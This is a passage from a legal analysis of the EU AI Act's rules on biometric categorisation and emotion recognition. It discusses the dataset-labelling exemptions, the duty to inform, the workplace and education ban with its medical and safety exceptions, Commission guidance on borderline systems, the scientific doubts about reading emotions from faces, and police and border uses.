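Article 5(1)(g) exempts from its ban the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, and the categorising of biometric data in law enforcement. The labelling exemption allows developers to check their training data for bias. If a recruitment algorithm learned from data in which one ethnic group had worse outcomes, it may invite fewer members of that group to interviews. Developers cannot correct this without knowing which records belong to the group. The European Commission notes in its 2025 guidelines that the Act's data quality rules may require such labelling.

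Its other examples include sorting patients' images by skin or eye colour to help diagnose cancer, and filtering suspected child abuse material. Police may label victims by age, gender, hair colour or scars, and label abusers' hands by finger length or tattoos, to identify people or link cases.

The exemption in recital 30, as given on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 30* page, differs from the article's in two ways. It covers "categorisation" of datasets in general and mentions law enforcement only as an example, whereas the article allows categorising only in law enforcement. It also requires lawfully acquired data for categorisation, while the article requires it only for labelling and filtering. A private company should not rely on the wider wording, because a recital cannot enlarge an exception. The recital's requirement of lawful acquisition is a more plausible guide for the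 police, since it would be odd for the exemption to cover images they collected illegally.

A labelling tool that is exempt from the ban can still be high-risk. The Council of Europe classes all exempt labelling as high-risk, which goes too far, since sorting images by hair colour involves no sensitive trait. But a tool that labels faces by race does infer an attribute protected under Article 9(1), and the draft expects most systems excepted from a ban to be high-risk. The Commission's subtraction of the banned traits from point 1(b) is therefore only a rule of thumb, because those traits are covered by that point whenever the ban does not apply. Developers who label data to reduce discrimination may have to comply with the high-risk rules, unless the Article 6(3) exemption for modest tasks applies.

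### The duty to inform

For age estimation and gender-based advertising, the main remaining obligation comes from Article 50(3). Since 2 August 2026, organisations that use a biometric categorisation system have had to tell the people exposed to it that it is operating, and to process their data in line with data protection law. The duty also covers high-risk systems, but not systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crime, subject to appropriate safeguards. Police therefore need not tell people when they use a permitted system to look for someone who matches a witness's description.

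A voluntary code of practice accompanies other parts of Article 50, but the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) notes that it does not cover this duty. The main aid is therefore the Commission's transparency guidelines, which are not binding. The Commission approved their content on 20 July 2026, stating in *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) that they would apply only after formal adoption in all languages. Its page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and offers 23 language versions.

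The duty applies whether the system works live or on recordings, according to *AI Transparency* (2026), a summary of the guidelines by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. A shop that estimates customers' ages from last week's footage would therefore need a notice where it films them, because they will have left by the time the software runs. Organisations may choose the form of the notice as long as it is clear, distinguishable and accessible. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small companies.

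AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, gives facial age grouping as its example of biometric categorisation in *AI systems for biometric categorisation and emotion recognition*. An organisation using such a system must tell people about it before they are exposed to it, or at first contact at the latest. The notice can use text, an icon, speech or a combination, and should suit the place, the length of exposure and the likely audience, such as children or people with disabilities. AKOS adds that Article 50 does not oblige the organisation to explain why it uses the system, although the GDPR may.

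## Inferring emotions and intentions

Article 3(39) of the EU AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one for identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Point 1(c) of Annex III lists these systems as high-risk, and Article 5(1)(f) bans AI that infers emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the Commission's interpretation, software that guesses a shopper's age from her face is not high-risk, but it becomes high-risk if it also guesses whether she is annoyed, because that makes it an emotion recognition system.

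### What counts as an emotion

Recital 18, as reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 18* page, repeats the definition and adds eleven examples, including happiness, anger, embarrassment, contempt and amusement. The list is not exhaustive, and the European Commission interprets "emotions" broadly, so a provider cannot avoid the rules by claiming that its system detects an "angry attitude" rather than anger.

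The recital also makes two exclusions that are not in Article 3(39). It excludes physical states such as pain or fatigue. It also excludes the mere detection of "readily apparent" expressions, gestures or movements, such as a frown, a wave or a raised voice, unless the system uses them to identify or infer an emotion.

The exclusion for apparent expressions changes little, because a smile is not itself an emotion and the article covers only systems that infer emotions. The exclusion for physical states has more effect because it includes pain, which is harder to call purely physical than fatigue. The International Association for the Study of Pain defines pain as a "sensory and emotional experience". Software that detects pain from the faces of patients who cannot speak is therefore outside point 1(c) mainly because of the recital, although it may be high-risk as a medical device. A court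 would probably accept the exclusion, since the Act does not define "emotions" and courts can use a recital to determine which meaning lawmakers intended.

### Why the ban's wording matters

Article 5(1)(f) bans "AI systems to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and educational institutions. It does not use the term "emotion recognition system" or mention identification, intentions or biometric data. The European Commission nevertheless applies the definition of that term in Article 3(39). It reasons that inferring an emotion generally involves identifying it, so the ban must cover both. It also limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, so that its scope is similar to that of the high-risk listing and the duty to inform, which use the defined term.

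Taken literally, the article forbids an employer to run sentiment analysis on staff emails, but the Commission excludes this because text is not biometric data. In another respect, the Commission reads the ban more broadly than the article's literal wording, because it includes intentions as well as emotions. Another post in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* series gives the example of software that analyses an employee's face in video calls to detect whether she intends to resign.

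The obvious objection is that lawmakers who use different words usually mean different things. The neighbouring bans support this objection because they use defined terms. Article 5(1)(g) refers to "biometric categorisation systems" and adds that they work on biometric data, and Article 5(1)(h) refers to "remote biometric identification systems". The ban on inferring emotions does not use the matching defined term, which suggests that the difference was deliberate.

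Recital 44, which explains the ban, gives some support to the Commission's view that the ban is limited to biometric data. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 44* page describes the risks of systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data. Its scientific concerns are also about how people express emotions, which fits faces and voices better than emails. But an employee is in an equally weak position whether her manager scans her emails or her face for signs of anger, and a court might not accept a limit that isn't in the article.

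Commentators disagree about whether the ban covers inferring intentions. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that it seems to leave them out. *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, on Wolters Kluwer's law blog, includes them, as does the Dutch data protection authority. EPIC (2024), an American privacy group, also included them when it described the ban in comments to that authority. Recital 44 does mention intentions, contrary to the Forum's claim, but the sentence that calls for the ban refers only to people's "emotional state".

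The Forum's conclusion is still the safer one. Breaches of the ban carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, so companies should be able to rely on its wording. The dispute affects few systems, because software that predicts resignations by detecting frustration also infers an emotion. On the Forum's reading, software that predicts resignations directly from facial movements would escape the ban but would still be high-risk.

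### Both ends of a call

A call centre that uses voice analysis to track its employees' anger breaks the ban. The Act allows it to use the same technology to detect anger in customers, for example to pass them from a chatbot to a human agent, but the European Commission classes such a system as high-risk in its 2026 draft. Under Article 50(3), the company must tell customers about the system.

Both voices are on the same call, so the company has to make sure that the software analyses only the customer's. On the Commission's reading, the ban would still allow the company to monitor its agents by running sentiment analysis on transcripts of what they say, or by ranking them on how many of their customers sound angry. The ranking would not involve inferring the agents' own emotions. Both systems would probably be high-risk under point 4(b), which covers monitoring workers' performance and behaviour.

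The 2025 guidelines allow emotion recognition for an agent's personal training if HR staff do not see the results and the results cannot affect assessment or promotion. Article 5(1)(f) has no exception for training. The European Commission presumably considers the practice harmless because the employer gains no power over the worker. That may be true, but the reading is generous given that the Commission wants the written exceptions interpreted narrowly.

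The purpose of the ban also explains why it does not protect customers, even though a customer in a shop is literally "a natural person" in a workplace. The Commission relies on recital 44, which links the ban to the imbalance of power at work and in education. On this basis, a supermarket may use cameras to detect customers who seem about to commit a robbery, provided it has sufficient safeguards and does not track its employees.

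Customers have some protection under the GDPR. In 2022, the Hungarian data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had breached the GDPR by using AI to analyse the emotions of employees and customers, and ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions in voice recordings. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the authority treated the voice data as ordinary personal data. The GDPR can therefore restrict such analysis even if the voice measurements are too coarse to identify anyone.

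### Borderline systems

The European Commission classifies the following systems in its two sets of guidelines.

| System | Commission's view |
|---|---|
| Device that counts how often newsreaders smile | Not emotion recognition |
| Software that infers from a missing smile that an employee is unhappy | Banned |
| Car camera that detects a drowsy driver | Not emotion recognition |
| School software that infers students' interest and attention | Banned |
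| Device that measures employees' boredom or anxiety | Banned, unless those states pose a specific danger |
| Police body camera that flags an "aggressive posture" | High-risk |
| Cameras that screen the mood of a concert audience | High-risk |
| Smartwatch that monitors its wearer's mood | High-risk |
| AI companion intended to read emotions from a user's voice | High-risk |

Newsreaders are employees, so their employer may count their smiles but may not infer whether they are happy. Wolters Kluwer warns that developers could exploit this distinction by presenting an emotion detector as a tool that only records expressions. A shop could also buy a smile counter and let managers conclude that a cashier who rarely smiles is unhappy.

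A court might be able to stop this under Recital 18, because the exclusion ends once expressions are "used for" inferring emotions, and those words do not require the software to draw the inference. *Teaching without emotions*, a blog post on the ban in education, similarly argues that detection and inference are hard to separate once the output leads to conclusions about someone's inner state. However, the definition in Article 3(39) depends on the system's purpose, so the case against the shop would be stronger than the case against a developer that sold it an ordinary counter.

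Drowsiness and attention are hard to separate because software infers both from the eyes, face and posture. The Commission treats a driver who "loses focus" as being in a physical state, but a student's attention as something closer to an emotion. The recital's examples include neither attention nor interest. The distinction makes more sense if it depends on what the software infers. A school may use software to track where a student looks during an exam to detect cheating, but it breaks the ban if the software also infers anxiety from her eye movements.

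Stress could count as an emotion or a physical state, since it has both mental and physical symptoms. The 2025 guidelines rule out general monitoring of stress at work, and Wolters Kluwer takes this to suggest that the Commission regards stress as an emotion. The inference is reasonable, but the guidelines do not settle the point. One of their examples is a device that measures "anxiety based on measured stress levels", where stress is the signal and anxiety is the emotion. A provider could still argue that its stress-monitoring wristband reports only physical strain.

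The body camera in the 2026 draft analyses a person's gait, posture, movement and face to assess whether they are likely to start a fight. The European Commission calls this emotion recognition because the system infers anger. The Commission could have reached the same result more directly by relying on intention, which Article 3(39) also covers, since the police want to know what the person is about to do. A camera that only reported a raised fist would be detecting an apparent gesture, which is not emotion recognition.

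A system that analyses people's voices, faces and movements at a stadium concert to find where the mood is turning aggressive infers individuals' emotions, whereas one that measures only the general noise and mood does not. The first kind of system will also capture the security guards working there. The Commission keeps such systems outside the ban on inferring emotions in the workplace because they do not target staff, but it expects operators to use safeguards and ensure that the systems do not harm employees.

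The smartwatch is high-risk even if only its wearer sees the results, because Article 3(39) makes no exception for private use of the results. This seems strict for a device that people buy to understand their own moods.

An AI companion that only reads typed messages does not use biometric data, but one intended to infer emotions from voice or video calls is high-risk. (The draft places the voice or video companion under point 1(b), apparently by mistake for 1(c).) A general voice assistant that adapts its tone when a user sounds upset is harder to classify. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that, under the draft, a general-purpose system can be high-risk if its documentation and marketing do not consistently exclude high-risk uses. A provider that advertises an assistant as sensitive to its users' feelings would have trouble denying that it is intended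 to infer emotions.

### Medical and safety reasons

The European Commission interprets the exception to the workplace and education ban narrowly. Therapeutic use means using a medical device with a CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. Safety means protecting life and health, so an employer cannot use the exception to prevent theft or fraud. Any permitted use must be strictly necessary, with limits on how long it lasts and whom it covers. The employer must also consider less intrusive alternatives and may not reuse the data for another purpose, such as judging performance.

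Software that detects burnout or depression among employees fails this test. The Commission treats such monitoring as a check on general wellbeing rather than treatment, even though depression is an illness. One practical reason for this strictness is that employers' wellness programmes are often closely linked to tracking productivity, as Wolters Kluwer observes. The Commission recognises the benefits of emotion recognition for diagnosis in its guidelines, but does not discuss the harder case of a doctor using a certified device to diagnose depression in an employee who has asked for help.

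The exception covers tools that help employees or students with autism, for example by helping them understand their colleagues' emotions. It can also cover monitoring stress or concentration in people who work with dangerous machines or chemicals. Fatigue detectors do not need the exception because recital 18 already excludes them. Member States may adopt stricter rules for workers, including a ban on medical uses.

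### What a face reveals

Recital 44 states that there are "serious concerns" about the scientific basis of emotion recognition and lists three shortcomings: limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. All three match the conclusions of *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a review the European Commission cites in its guidelines. The review tested the common view that a particular facial movement reveals a particular emotion. *Emotion Recognition Technology and Fundamental Rights* (Pereira and Rodrigues, 2025) reports that most systems rely on a version of this view, psychologist Paul Ekman's theory that people everywhere show six basic emotions through the same facial expressions.

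Barrett and colleagues reviewed more than 1,000 studies and found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but not reliably enough to infer the emotion from the face. The same movement can accompany different emotions or none, and expressions vary between cultures and situations. Barrett told the Verge in 2019 that people scowl, on average, less than 30% of the time when they are angry, and often scowl when they are not. Software that treated scowls as anger would therefore miss more than 70% of cases of anger, even if it recognised every scowl.

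Later research has found more regularity across cultures. *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen, Keltner and colleagues, 2021) used machine learning to analyse six million videos from 144 countries. The links between expressions and social contexts were about 70% the same across twelve world regions, which weakens the claim that expressions depend mostly on culture. The study measured the situations in which expressions appeared, not what people felt, so it does not show that an employer can read an individual's feelings. Neither work shows how well software performs when it combines faces with voices or heart rates, so recital 44 makes a broader claim than the evidence on faces alone supports.

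### Police and border control

The scientific doubts do not explain why the ban covers only work and education. If a scowl is poor evidence that an employee is angry, it is no better evidence that someone stopped by the police is angry. Biometric Update's *Is the EU AI Act leaving a backdoor for emotion recognition* contrasted the doubts expressed in the Act with its tolerance of the technology. The article wrongly reported that Article 5 omits emotion recognition, but the contrast holds outside workplaces and schools.

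In 2021, the EU's data protection authorities called inferring emotions with AI "highly undesirable" and wanted a general ban, with exceptions for health or research. The Commission's proposal that year contained no such ban and classed police and migration uses as high-risk. Parliament's amendments of June 2023 would have banned inferring emotions in law enforcement, border management, workplaces and education, but the final Act kept only the bans for workplaces and education. Police and border authorities can therefore still use emotion recognition where other law permits it. Points 6(b) and 7(a) of Annex III separately list polygraphs and similar tools as high-risk.

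iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded research project that ran from 2016 to 2019, tested a border-control system that analysed travellers' faces for signs of lying as they answered questions.

The Act singles out work and education mainly because of the imbalance of power there, combined with the intrusiveness of the technology. Workers and students are vulnerable because the same institution can watch them every day and decides on their pay or grades. But an asylum seeker facing a border official has even less power, and a wrong inference may do them more harm than losing a promotion would do a worker. This reasoning therefore supports extending the ban to police and border control at least as strongly as it supports limiting it to work and education.

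Defenders can still argue that high-risk duties, such as testing and human oversight, can make police uses acceptable. This is more plausible for an investigator who reviews a recording than for an officer on patrol, who may have only seconds to judge whether a body camera has correctly flagged an aggressive posture.
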